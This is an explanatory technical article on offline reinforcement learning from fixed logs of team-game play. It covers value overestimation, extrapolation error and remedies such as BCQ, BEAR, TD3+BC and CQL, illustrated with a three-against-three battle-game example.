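# Offline reinforcement learning from logs of human play: distributional shift and value overestimation in team games

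## What it means to learn from a fixed log of play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward. Usually the program acts, observes the result, adjusts, and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of records of someone else's decisions, and it has to find a way of deciding that earns more reward than theirs did. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, liken this set-up to ordinary supervised learning, where a program trains on a stored collection of examples. The goal is still to collect as much reward as possible once the program is in use.

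Games and sports produce many records of play. Here, a *log* is a fixed set of recorded play (observations, actions and results) that the learner cannot add to. Research on learning from such logs uses records of humans playing one-against-one games, programs playing team games among themselves, and humans playing team games. The last kind is the scarcest, and findings from the other two may not apply to it.

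### One row of a log

Our example is a match between two teams of three, Blue and Red, in a game like *Honor of Kings*, a Chinese battle game with over 100 million daily players. Each player controls one hero. Heroes kill monsters and computer-controlled soldiers ("creeps") for gold and experience, fight one another, and win by destroying the crystal in the enemy base. *Hokoff* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released logs of the game's three-against-three mode. Trained programs played those matches, but a log of human play could have the same columns. The row below is invented and follows Hokoff's design.

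| Player | What the player sees (in part) | Action | Raw reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | Red 1, badly hurt, by the middle turret | Skill aimed at Red 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blue 2 | Red 1 and Blue 1 | Basic attack on Red 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Blue 3 | Turret and creeps, no enemy hero | Attack on the turret | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Red 1 | Blue 2, but not Blue 1 | Retreat | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Red 2 | A monster in the wilderness | Attack on the monster | 0.1 | −0.2 |
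| Red 3 | Nothing but its own base | Walk to the middle | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The row ends with the next state, in which Red 1 is temporarily dead, the turret has lost some health, and Blue 1 is within the turret's range.

The *state* is everything that is true of the match at one instant. Each player sees only part of it, called an *observation*, because a "fog of war" hides whatever lies outside a hero's field of view. In Hokoff, an observation is a list of 4,586 numbers that represent a small map of barriers and grass, the condition of heroes, creeps, monsters and turrets, and a few facts about the match as a whole.

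An *action* in Hokoff has five parts: which button to press (13 choices), which way to move (25), where to aim a skill along two axes (42 each), and whom to target (39). These give about 22 million combinations for a single hero, although many differ only in parts that have no effect with the chosen button, such as the aim when the hero is walking.

The *reward* is a number that scores what just happened. Qu and colleagues build it as a weighted sum of items such as gold, experience, damage, kills, assists, deaths, turret health and the destruction of the crystal. They then subtract the enemy team's average from each hero's sum. In the table, Blue's raw average is 0.3 and Red's is −0.1, so subtracting adds 0.1 to each Blue player's reward and takes 0.3 from each Red player's. The six final rewards add up to zero, as they would for any raw figures.

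### Action values and the Q-learning target

For the moment, treat the other five players as part of the scenery and look at Blue 1 alone. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: given a state s, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action a. If Blue 1 follows one policy from now on, rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on arrive step after step. Their *discounted return* is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

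where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number above 0 and at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37.

The state value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. A player who knew the Q-values of the best policy could play optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

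Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989 on which much of the later work builds, estimates those values one row at a time. For each row it forms a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and moves its current estimate of Q(s, a) towards that target, typically by reducing the squared difference between the two. Here s and a are the state and action in the row, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The symbol a′ stands for any action available in s′, and "max" picks out the highest current estimate among them. The factor γ is there because that value lies one step in the future. If the match ends at this row, the target is r alone.

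Suppose Blue 1's reward is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the current estimates are 1.0 for retreating, 1.5 for hitting the turret and 2.0 for chasing Red 2. The target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.4. If the estimate for Blue 1's original action was 1.9, the update raises it toward 2.4.

The target contains a value estimate, so Q-learning trains one estimate on another, which is called *bootstrapping*. The row supplies s, a, r and s′, but the algorithm picks a′ using its own estimates, and it may pick an action that no player in the log ever took in that situation.

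Learning from a log therefore involves two policies. The *behaviour policy* produced the actions in the log. For human matches, it is a mixture of many players' habits, and nobody has written it down. The *target policy* is the one the program is learning, and its actions may differ from those in the log.

### Copying, playing, and learning from the log

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest use of a log. It trains a program to predict what Blue 1 did from what Blue 1 saw, without using reward. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the method assumes an expert made the log. If the logged players vary in skill, the program learns their blunders along with their good moves.

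Cloning has a weakness even when every row in the log carries the best possible action. Levine and colleagues describe a known result for this case. If the clone errs with probability ε in states like those in the log, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over a match of H decisions grows as H²ε. The bound would grow as Hε if the clone could instead play and be given the right answers for the states it reached itself. With a thousand decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, Hε is one mistake, while H²ε is a thousand, which guarantees nothing because the match has only a thousand decisions.

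The gap arises because one mistake can put the clone in a position that the experts never reached. Its measured error rate doesn't apply there, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the match. This is a worst case, and a clone trained on a broad log may do much better. But it is a first example of *distributional shift*, the difference between the states and actions in the log and those that the target policy would produce.

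In *online reinforcement learning*, the program collects rows by playing with its current policy, updates its estimates, and collects more with the new policy. In a game it also needs opponents, and *self-play* supplies them by having a policy play against itself or earlier versions of itself. Murphy describes the basic form for symmetric two-sided games. One policy plays both sides, with the position relabelled so that each side sees it as its own. The opponent then becomes part of the environment, so any single-player method can be used. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. In games with hidden information, plain self-play can cycle through policies without settling, and the resulting policies can be easy to exploit. This is one reason to keep a range of older versions as opponents.

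*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed log, as cloning does, and a reward, as online learning does. Levine and colleagues note that the simplest version is ordinary Q-learning with the log loaded into its memory and no new moves collected, but they warn that such simple conversions are often ineffective. Many older algorithms are "off-policy", meaning they can learn from moves that a different policy made. Most of them still collect new play as they learn, so "off-policy" does not mean the same as "offline".

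Rewards let the learner combine the good parts of different matches, whereas a clone cannot tell which parts are good. Suppose that in one match Blue wins a fight at the middle turret, then wanders off and loses. In another match, a different Blue team reaches much the same position by luck, pushes on to the crystal and wins. Q-learning can carry the value of the second team's finish back, through the state that the two matches share, to the fight in the first match. The target policy can then fight like the first team and finish like the second, although no team in the log did both well. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly describes the aim as going beyond naive imitation by finding and exploiting the good parts of the behaviour policy.

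Working systems often mix the three. Cicero, which reached human level in Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, started by imitating human games and then improved through self-play, according to Murphy. Its final strength came partly from a human log, but that strength is not evidence of what offline learning can do, because the system also generated new games.

### Why anyone would give up play

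When new games are easy and safe to run, the case for training only offline is weak. Murphy calls offline learning fundamentally more limited than online learning because the learner cannot explore the consequences of its own actions, and describes a growing interest in training offline first and then online. The programs that played Hokoff's matches had learned through online training.

Often a learning program has no environment to play in. Nobody can rerun a football match ten thousand times overnight, and a commercial video game may have no version that outsiders can connect a program to. In other cases play is possible but impractical. Online learning needs fresh data after every change of policy, which the 2022 survey describes as prohibitively expensive in the real world. Levine and colleagues give health care and driving as fields where a half-trained policy would also be dangerous.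 In the three-against-three match the obstacle is mostly other people's time, because a program that learns alongside humans needs five of them for every game, including all the early games in which it plays badly.

Another reason to learn from human logs is to get play that people recognise. Self-play rewards only winning, so a team of copies may settle on habits that a human teammate cannot understand. Learning from a log of human matches keeps the policy close to what people do, but this also gives it less freedom to improve on human play.

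### A team game as a Markov game

The standard model that includes the other five players is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. That rule depends on the current state and the *joint action*, the combination of all six players' actions at that moment. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes team Markov games, in which all players share one reward, from competitive ones, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss.

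A three-against-three match is both cooperative and competitive. If each team in the table takes the average of its members' final rewards as a common score, Blue gets 0.4 and Red gets −0.4, so teammates share a score and the two teams' scores are opposed. Hokoff keeps the individual rewards, so the hero who lands the kill can earn more than the one who set it up, and teammates' interests overlap but are not identical.

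*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) analyzes a closely related arrangement, in which a team with a common reward faces a single adversary who loses whatever the team gains. The match would fit that description only if a single agent controlled all of Red. But Red is three players, each with their own partial view, and they can fail to coordinate just as Blue can.

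Partial observation changes what a policy can depend on. Blue 1 cannot act on the state, only on its own history of observations and actions, which Murphy writes as h. In *independent Q-learning*, the most direct extension of the single-player method, each player i keeps its own estimates and trains them towards

rᵢ + γ max Q(hᵢ′, aᵢ′)

as though the other players were part of the environment. But that environment has other people's decisions inside it. Murphy spells out what player i faces: the chance of each next state, given i's own action, is an average over everything the others might do, weighted by their policies. A row of the log therefore records how Blue 1's attack turned out against that particular Red 1, with that particular Blue 2 alongside. Swap the other five players and the same action in the same state can lead somewhere else, although the rules of the game have not changed.

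The best policy is also less clear when there are opponents, because it depends on how they play. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a log may cover so little of a game that one generally cannot check whether a proposed solution is an equilibrium. The later section on opponents discusses this problem.

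### The action nobody tried

Suppose that partway through training, the learner gives a high value to an odd action, such as Blue 1 walking alone past the turret to attack the crystal. An online learner will try it, die, collect the bad reward and lower the estimate. An offline learner cannot try it, and if no player in the log did either, no row contradicts the estimate and the target policy may come to depend on it. The learner cannot avoid all such estimates because, as Levine and colleagues stress, a policy has to act differently from the log to do better than the log. Offline learning therefore always involves guesses about what would have happened. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment that shows how much it matters that the learner cannot test its estimates. Two networks of identical design learned Atari video games from the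 same stream of experience, but only one of them chose the moves. This active network learned to play, while the passive one generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some action values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

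## How value estimates go wrong without new data, 1993 to 2019

Value estimates can be too high even when the learner can collect new data by playing. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified systematic overestimation as a main cause of failure when Q-learning uses a function approximator, a neural network or other formula that also gives values for situations missing from its data. The overestimation starts with the "max" in the Q-learning target.

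### The bias of the maximum

Suppose Blue 1 has ten actions in some state, all truly worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the target uses the largest of the ten, which almost always has a positive error. The learner therefore values the state at about 0.154 on average, when it is worth 0.

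The bias grows with the number of actions. With two actions it would be 0.056. With Hokoff's 22 million action combinations it would be about 0.55 if all the errors were independent. They wouldn't all be independent, because many combinations have the same effect.

Thrun and Schwartz considered errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m actions, they showed, the target is too high by at most

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

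on average. For ten actions and γ close to 1, that is about 0.82ε. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) explains that the bias reaches this limit when all actions are equally good. If one action is far better than the rest, small errors rarely change which estimate is highest, and the bias mostly disappears.

Values can be overestimated even when the errors are not random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero but are not all zero. They proved that if the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also fitted curves to the exact values of ten equally good actions at a few sampled states, leaving a different gap in the samples for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere, even though the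 samples contained no noise. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but had larger errors in the gaps. A large network trained on a log may similarly be accurate on the logged data and unreliable between the logged points.

Errors in value estimates harm the policy when they differ between actions, because the policy depends only on which action has the highest estimate. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the policy would not change.

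### How errors move from state to state

The bias accumulates if Blue 1 passes through a long run of such states. Suppose there are no rewards and γ = 0.9, so every true value is still 0. In the last state the maximum averages 0.154, so actions that lead there get a target of 0.9 × 0.154 = 0.139. If the estimates in the state before it have their own errors of the same size, the maximum there averages 0.139 + 0.154 = 0.293. One more step back it averages 0.417. Far enough back it approaches 0.154/(1 − 0.9) = 1.54, ten times the bias of a single state. With γ = 0.99 it would approach 15.4.

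The calculation is simplified, since real errors are not drawn anew at each step and vary in size, but the mechanism is general. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same backward spread, in which an estimate that is too high makes updates to earlier states too high as well. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that because the errors are uneven, bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better than others.

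They also found large overestimates in practice when they trained DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on Atari games. In the six games they show, DQN's value estimates were consistently higher than the returns its final policies earned. In two of those games, the overestimation was extreme, and scores fell when it began. These overestimates arose even though DQN could play without limit during training, so the ability to test actions reduces the problem without removing it.

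### A second opinion from the same data

A remedy for the bias of the maximum came in 2010 from van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*. The learner keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each row to update one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, it forms the target

r + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest estimate in A. So A selects the action and B supplies its value. In the example with ten worthless actions, A's estimate for a* is too high by 0.154 on average. B's error for the same action is independent of A's and averages 0, so the bias vanishes. When the actions differ in value, the method can err in the other direction. A sometimes selects an inferior action, B values it correctly, and the target is lower than the value of the best action.

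The two sets of estimates are less separate when neural networks produce them. Double DQN, the neural-network version of double Q-learning that van Hasselt and colleagues built in 2015, uses an older copy of the same network for its second set of estimates. *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that this method only partly reduces the bias. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that approximation errors can also create several sets of values that double Q-learning may converge to, some of which are not optimal.

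Double Q-learning removes a bias that comes from selecting among noisy estimates, but it adds no information about untested actions. The errors in A and B are independent because the two sets learn from different rows. However, if no player in the log ever walked past the turret to attack the crystal alone, neither set has a row for that action. In a table, both entries keep their initial values. In a neural network, both values are extrapolated from other actions, and two networks of the same design, trained on similar rows, can easily be wrong in the same direction. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), working on chemical reactors, likewise write in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that double Q-learning and delayed copies of the network slightly reduce offline overestimation but do not solve the underlying problem.

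### The deadly triad

The errors described so far grow towards a limit. Errors can also grow without bound when a learner combines function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a policy other than the target policy, which researchers call the *deadly triad*.

Value estimates can go wrong even in a toy version of the match. At every moment, Blue 1 can either hit the turret or attack the crystal. A network with one adjustable number, w, estimates the value of a turret hit as w and that of a crystal attack as 2w. The log contains only turret hits, none of which earned a reward, and the true value of both options is 0.

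In this example, w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9. The crystal attack has the higher estimate in the next state, so the target for a turret hit is 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is higher than the current estimate, so the update raises w. A higher w also raises the estimate for the crystal attack, which raises the next target. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to the target, w grows by 8% per row and passes 2,000 after a hundred rows.

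Without any one of the three ingredients, the growth stops:

- **No function approximation.** With a separate table entry for each option, the crystal estimate would stay at 2 and the turret estimate would rise to 1.8. Both would be wrong, but neither would run away.
- **No bootstrapping.** If the targets were the returns that the logged players went on to earn, w would shrink to 0.
- **No mismatch of policies.** If the log came from the target policy, it would contain crystal attacks. A failed attack that ended the match without reward has a target of 0. With the same step size, that one row would cut w by 40%, far more than a turret row adds.

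### Three logs of a hopping robot

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested whether standard deep learning methods fail when they learn from a large log without playing. They worked mainly with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose actions are continuous motor commands. A program cannot compare every option when actions are continuous, so the method they tested, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), uses two networks. A "critic" estimates action values, and an "actor" learns to output the action the critic rates highest.

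The researchers made three logs and trained a new DDPG agent on each without letting it collect any data.

| Log | Source of the data | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent did during 1 million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Highly unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | An agent's training over 1 million steps, with less noise; the offline agent learned from the same steps at the same time | Worse than the first agent in every trial; its estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable |
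| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained expert | Estimates diverged rapidly and the agent failed to learn |

To find the true values, they took 100 state-action pairs from the log, ran the offline agent's current policy from each to the end of the episode, and added up the discounted rewards. They used these runs only for measurement. The offline agent did much worse than the agent that generated the data in all three cases.

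The concurrent log gives the cleanest comparison, since both agents used the same algorithm and the same rows. Their different starting weights led them to favour different actions, but only one agent could test the actions it favoured. The expert log is perhaps more surprising. It had the best play but gave a very bad result, because it contained almost no data on what happens when the robot does something else, and the agent soon moved to actions that the expert never took.

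Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for the error in a value estimate that arises when the log does not match the states and actions of the target policy. They give three causes. The most obvious is missing data. The second is having too few examples of an action with random results, so that the outcomes in the log have the wrong frequencies. If Blue 1 attacked the crystal once in the log and happened to survive, the attack will look safe. The third is that training gives each row equal weight, so the network fits common actions closely and may fit rare ones badly, even when the target policy would always choose the rare ones.

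Their appendix gives a two-state example where every estimate for the logged actions is correct and the policy is still bad. Action 1 pays a reward of 1 in state X and leads to state Y. Action 0 in Y pays nothing and leads back to X. The log contains these two moves, which are the best possible. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 5.26 for action 1 in X and 4.74 for action 0 in Y. The learning method estimates an action's value from the nearest states in which someone took it. Since each action appears only once, the method gives action 1 a value of 5.26 in both states. The policy therefore chooses action 1 in Y as well, where it pays nothing.

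Fujimoto and colleagues argue that maximisation picks out positive extrapolation errors, not that all such errors are positive. This selection can be useful online, where it encourages exploration, but not offline.

They then compared DDPG with a version of DQN, two forms of behaviour cloning, and their own method, BCQ, which keeps the policy close to logged actions. They also added a fourth log of 100,000 steps by an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Only BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four logs, though cloning did best on the clean expert log. BCQ's value estimates also stayed stable, while those of DDPG and DQN did not. Because BCQ avoids unfamiliar actions, these results support the diagnosis that such actions cause the failure.

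The team also trained groups of four and ten value networks on the expert log, and trained a policy to choose actions to which the networks gave similar values. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still did not keep to the expert's actions. The networks could give similar values even to actions missing from the log.

The exceptions to these failures were two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, which DDPG learned well from only 5,000 random steps. Random movement covers most of what can happen in such tasks, but in a three-against-three match, a team pressing random buttons would rarely get near the enemy crystal.

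The problem also occurs when actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on Atari games, which have a small set of joystick moves, using logs from a single policy. The methods did worse than the policy that produced the logs. All of this evidence comes from programs acting alone, so it shows how the failure works but not how severe it would be in human team play.

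### How unseen actions corrupt the rest

An untested action would be less of a problem if its false value stayed where it was. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analysed how it spreads to actions that the log does contain. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error of an estimate after k rounds of Q-learning, and δₖ(s, a) the new error from round k, meaning the gap between the estimate and its target. Then

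ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′.

Training reduces δ only for state-action pairs in the log. Suppose γ is 0.9 and training keeps δ below 0.1 for all of these pairs. If the log contained every action, total errors would settle at or below 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. But if one action missing from the log has an error of 5 in the next state, the error of a logged action leading there can reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, even if the logged action appears a thousand times.

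More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic method on expert logs of different sizes for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The trained policies earned negative returns, while the value estimates became so large that the paper plots their logarithms. More data usually reduces ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises a small dataset, but larger logs did not fix this problem because the added expert steps mostly repeated the same actions.

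The team also made logs of 1 million steps from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies. Unexpectedly, a standard method often did well on the random log and failed on the near-optimal one. A random policy gives every action the same probability, so no action is out of distribution, whereas a near-optimal log contains hardly any mistakes to learn from. Behaviour cloning does better on the near-optimal log, since a clone of random play is useless.

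Restricting which actions a learner may consider can limit the spread of error but also give poor value estimates, as Kumar and colleagues showed on a small grid. The goal was at the bottom left, but the behaviour policy usually walked to the bottom right, with occasional random steps. Unrestricted Q-learning spread large errors from the rarely visited squares to the others. Evaluating only the behaviour policy spread much less error but gave poor values for reaching the goal, because that policy rarely went there. Allowing any action with reasonable support in the log did better than either.

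Their general result puts the two costs in one formula. If the learner may choose only from a certain set of policies, its long-run average loss compared with the best policy is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C × δ + α(1 − γ)/γ]

Here δ is the average size of new errors under the worst choice of permitted policy. C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the states in the log, and α measures the loss from excluding the best policy. If the only permitted policy is the one that made the log, C is 1. A larger set lowers α but raises C, which becomes infinite if the policies can reach states that the log never contains. The factor in front is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so small errors can matter a great deal in long games. BEAR, the algorithm built on this analysis, restricts which actions the learner may choose but not how often it chooses them.

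### Beyond the edge of the logged actions

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines which untested actions the learner favors. It divides them by whether they fall inside the *convex hull* of the logged actions, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. If players aimed a skill at 20 and 40 degrees, an untested aim of 30 degrees is inside the hull and one of 80 degrees is outside.

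Within the convex hull of the logged data, a network can interpolate between examples, but outside it, common networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line. If the value estimate was rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising, so the highest estimate lies as far from the logged data as the game's rules allow.

To check this, the researchers trained value networks only on logged pairs, with no maximum in the target, and then looked for the action with the highest estimate in each state. They measured each action's size as a fraction of the largest possible size.

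| Log | Average logged action | Average highest-value action |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The highest-value actions were close to the limit in every case. Layer normalisation, a common technique for keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range, barely changed this. The risk grows with the number of action dimensions, because a rising value estimate along any one of them is enough to move the policy away from the logged actions.

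This kind of extrapolation applies most directly to continuous actions such as aim and direction. Buttons have no natural order, so there is no range to extrapolate beyond. A network with a separate output for each button can still give an unpressed button almost any value, but the direction of the error is unpredictable. In team games, each added player also multiplies the number of joint actions, as a later section describes.

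### Unseen states

During training, distributional shift corrupts value estimates only through unseen actions, because the next action, a′, is the only part of a Q-learning update that can be missing from the log. Unseen states appear later, when the finished policy plays.

Unseen states are a problem for behaviour cloning too, although it has no value estimates to inflate. The H²ε bound on a clone's mistakes, given earlier, follows from a short argument. Suppose the clone makes its first mistake at decision t, with probability at most ε, and in the worst case gets every later decision wrong. That costs H − t + 1 mistakes. Adding up over all t gives at most

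ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

which is never more than H²ε. For a fight of 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to about 5 mistakes. If the clone could recover after each mistake, the expected number would be 0.1.

A policy that improves on the log is likely to meet more unseen states than a clone, because it is meant to play differently. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, trained an agent offline on a log of random HalfCheetah movements. They then used a separate network to estimate how typical a state and action were of that log. The estimates for the agent's own play differed clearly from those for the logged play. Offline training can turn such random data into a policy that runs, and running takes the robot through positions that random movements do not reach.

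New data does not immediately correct the value estimates in those positions. Lee and colleagues trained an agent on the log of a half-trained policy, then let it continue training on only its own new experience. Its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000, because the value estimates were unreliable in the new states and bootstrapping from them damaged a working policy.

### The passive learner

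*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends Fujimoto and colleagues' concurrent experiment with a comparison of active and passive Atari agents. Both agents used Double DQN, the standard remedy for overestimation, but the passive agent still failed. The researchers then removed the suspected causes one at a time.

The first experiments examined bootstrapping. In one, the passive network took its targets from the active network, so both trained on the same data towards the same target values. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games.

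In another version, they trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing while the copy learned from its games. The copy began as a strong player with data from its own starting policy, about as favourable a start as an offline learner could have. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the original agent earned, which removed both bootstrapping and the maximum from training. The network predicted returns well for common actions but less accurately for rare ones, and a few overestimates among the rare actions were enough to ruin play.

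This revises Kumar and colleagues' analysis. Bootstrapping can greatly enlarge an error and spread it to well-tested actions, but a policy can fail without it. One bad, rarely tried action only has to receive a higher value estimate than a good one. The policy then drifts into states for which it has even less data. The researchers distinguish this failure from the deadly triad, in which the estimates themselves diverge during training.

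The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions, but not when the game itself randomly repeated moves, which added no new choices to the log. A larger memory of past play slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and training longer on the same data made things worse. Earlier work had obtained strong offline results on Atari with logs of entire training runs. Those logs held 200 million steps, compared with 1 million in the researchers' standard memory, and the researchers suspect that this explains the difference. Their evidence is therefore strongest for narrow logs.

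In small control tasks, wider networks generally reduced the gap between the two agents and deeper ones increased it. On Atari, the passive agent played about as well as the active one when it shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network.

The most effective change was to add data from the passive agent's own play. The gap shrank substantially when this data made up 10 to 20% of the agent's training data, and disappeared when it made up half. An offline learner can't collect such data, so it needs another way to keep untested actions from getting the highest value estimates.

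## Remedies for a single learner, from 2019

Offline methods since 2019 differ mainly in how they handle an untested action with a high value estimate. A single update shows the differences. Suppose Blue 1 earned a reward of 0.6, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the log contains many visits to the next state. Players retreated in 50% of those visits, hit the turret in 40% and chased Red 2 in 10%. The learner correctly values these actions at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, respectively. Nobody attacked the crystal alone. The true value of that action is −1, but the network extrapolates a value of 5.0. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so its target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.1. Using the best logged action would give 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.4.

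Researchers have compared the remedies mostly on D4RL, a public collection of logs from 2020, largely from simulated robot tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. Scores from before 2025 show how the ideas developed, but they don't settle which method is best today. They may also overstate how well the methods work, since researchers often choose settings by testing policies in the environment, which someone with only a log can't do. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried six settings of each method this way.

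### Staying near the log

BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In the next state, the model proposes n candidate actions and a second network may shift each one by at most Φ. The target is

r + γ max [λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂)]

where the outer "max" covers only the candidates, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates of two value networks. A λ above one half gives the lower estimate more weight, which penalises actions on which the networks disagree. In the example, the model proposes retreats, turret hits and the occasional chase, so the target is at most 2.4. The crystal attack keeps its estimate of 5.0, but that number enters a target only if the generative model proposes the attack by mistake.

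The settings n and Φ place BCQ between behavioural cloning, which it matches with one candidate and no shift, and Q-learning, which it matches with unlimited candidates and shifts. With few candidates, BCQ can easily miss a rare good action. For example, ten random draws from the logged behaviour would contain no chase about 35% of the time.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a version of BCQ with a table of values does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof requires that an action always has the same result in the same state. From Blue 1's point of view, a match with five other people does not meet that condition.

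In 2019, Kumar and colleagues introduced BEAR, which relaxes BCQ's restriction. They argued that a policy that must resemble the log will stay poor if the log is poor. If players chased Red 2 in 10% of visits, such a policy cannot chase every time, even when chasing is clearly best. BEAR allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is above a threshold ε, and the policy may take that action at any frequency. The true probabilities are unknown, so BEAR compares samples of the policy's actions with samples from the log, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. A lower ε allows more rare but good moves, but it also lets the policy reach states for which the log has little data.

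Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without a model of the log altogether. They took TD3, a standard actor-critic method, and changed one line of it. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and λ sets how much value counts against imitation. Suppose Blue 1 can aim a skill anywhere from −1 to 1, the logged aim was 0.2, and the value estimate wrongly rises by 1 for each unit the aim moves to the right. The best compromise is λ/2 to the right of the logged aim. With λ = 0.5, the policy aims at 0.45. With λ = 2, it goes all the way to the limit of 1. The false slope remains in the value network, and only the imitation term keeps the policy from following it.

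The squared distance works poorly when players act differently in the same situation. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, show that the imitation term amounts to a penalty on distance from the average logged action. If half the players dodge left and half dodge right, this penalty favors standing still, even though no player did that.

TD3+BC matched the best methods of its time in less than half the running time. But Fujimoto and Gu found that all the offline methods they tested, including their own, produced erratic policies. A policy with a good average could do very badly in one of ten test episodes, and results depended on when training stopped. This is a bigger problem offline because an online learner can go back to an earlier version or keep training, while an offline learner may have only one chance to choose a policy.

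### Pessimistic values

Instead of restricting the policy, a learner can lower the suspicious estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For a row with state s and logged action a, their method, CQL, minimises

α [log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)] + ½ [Q(s, a) − target]²

where the sum runs over every available action b. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum. If the four actions in the example have estimates of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 5.0, it equals 5.09. If the logged action was a turret hit, the penalty is α × (5.09 − 1.5) = 3.59α.

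Training on this penalty lowers each action's estimate in proportion to its share of the sum of exponentials, which is 91% for the crystal attack. It also raises the estimate of the logged action. The squared error pulls the estimates of logged actions back towards their targets, but no row does this for the crystal attack, so its estimate keeps falling until its share is very small.

CQL's main theoretical claim is that, if α is large enough, its estimates for a state, averaged over the actions the policy would take there, are with high probability a lower bound on the policy's true value. Estimates for single actions can still be too high. The proofs cover tables of values, linear models and some idealised neural networks. They also assume, for simplicity, that every action has a nonzero probability in the log, an assumption that fails for the crystal attack.

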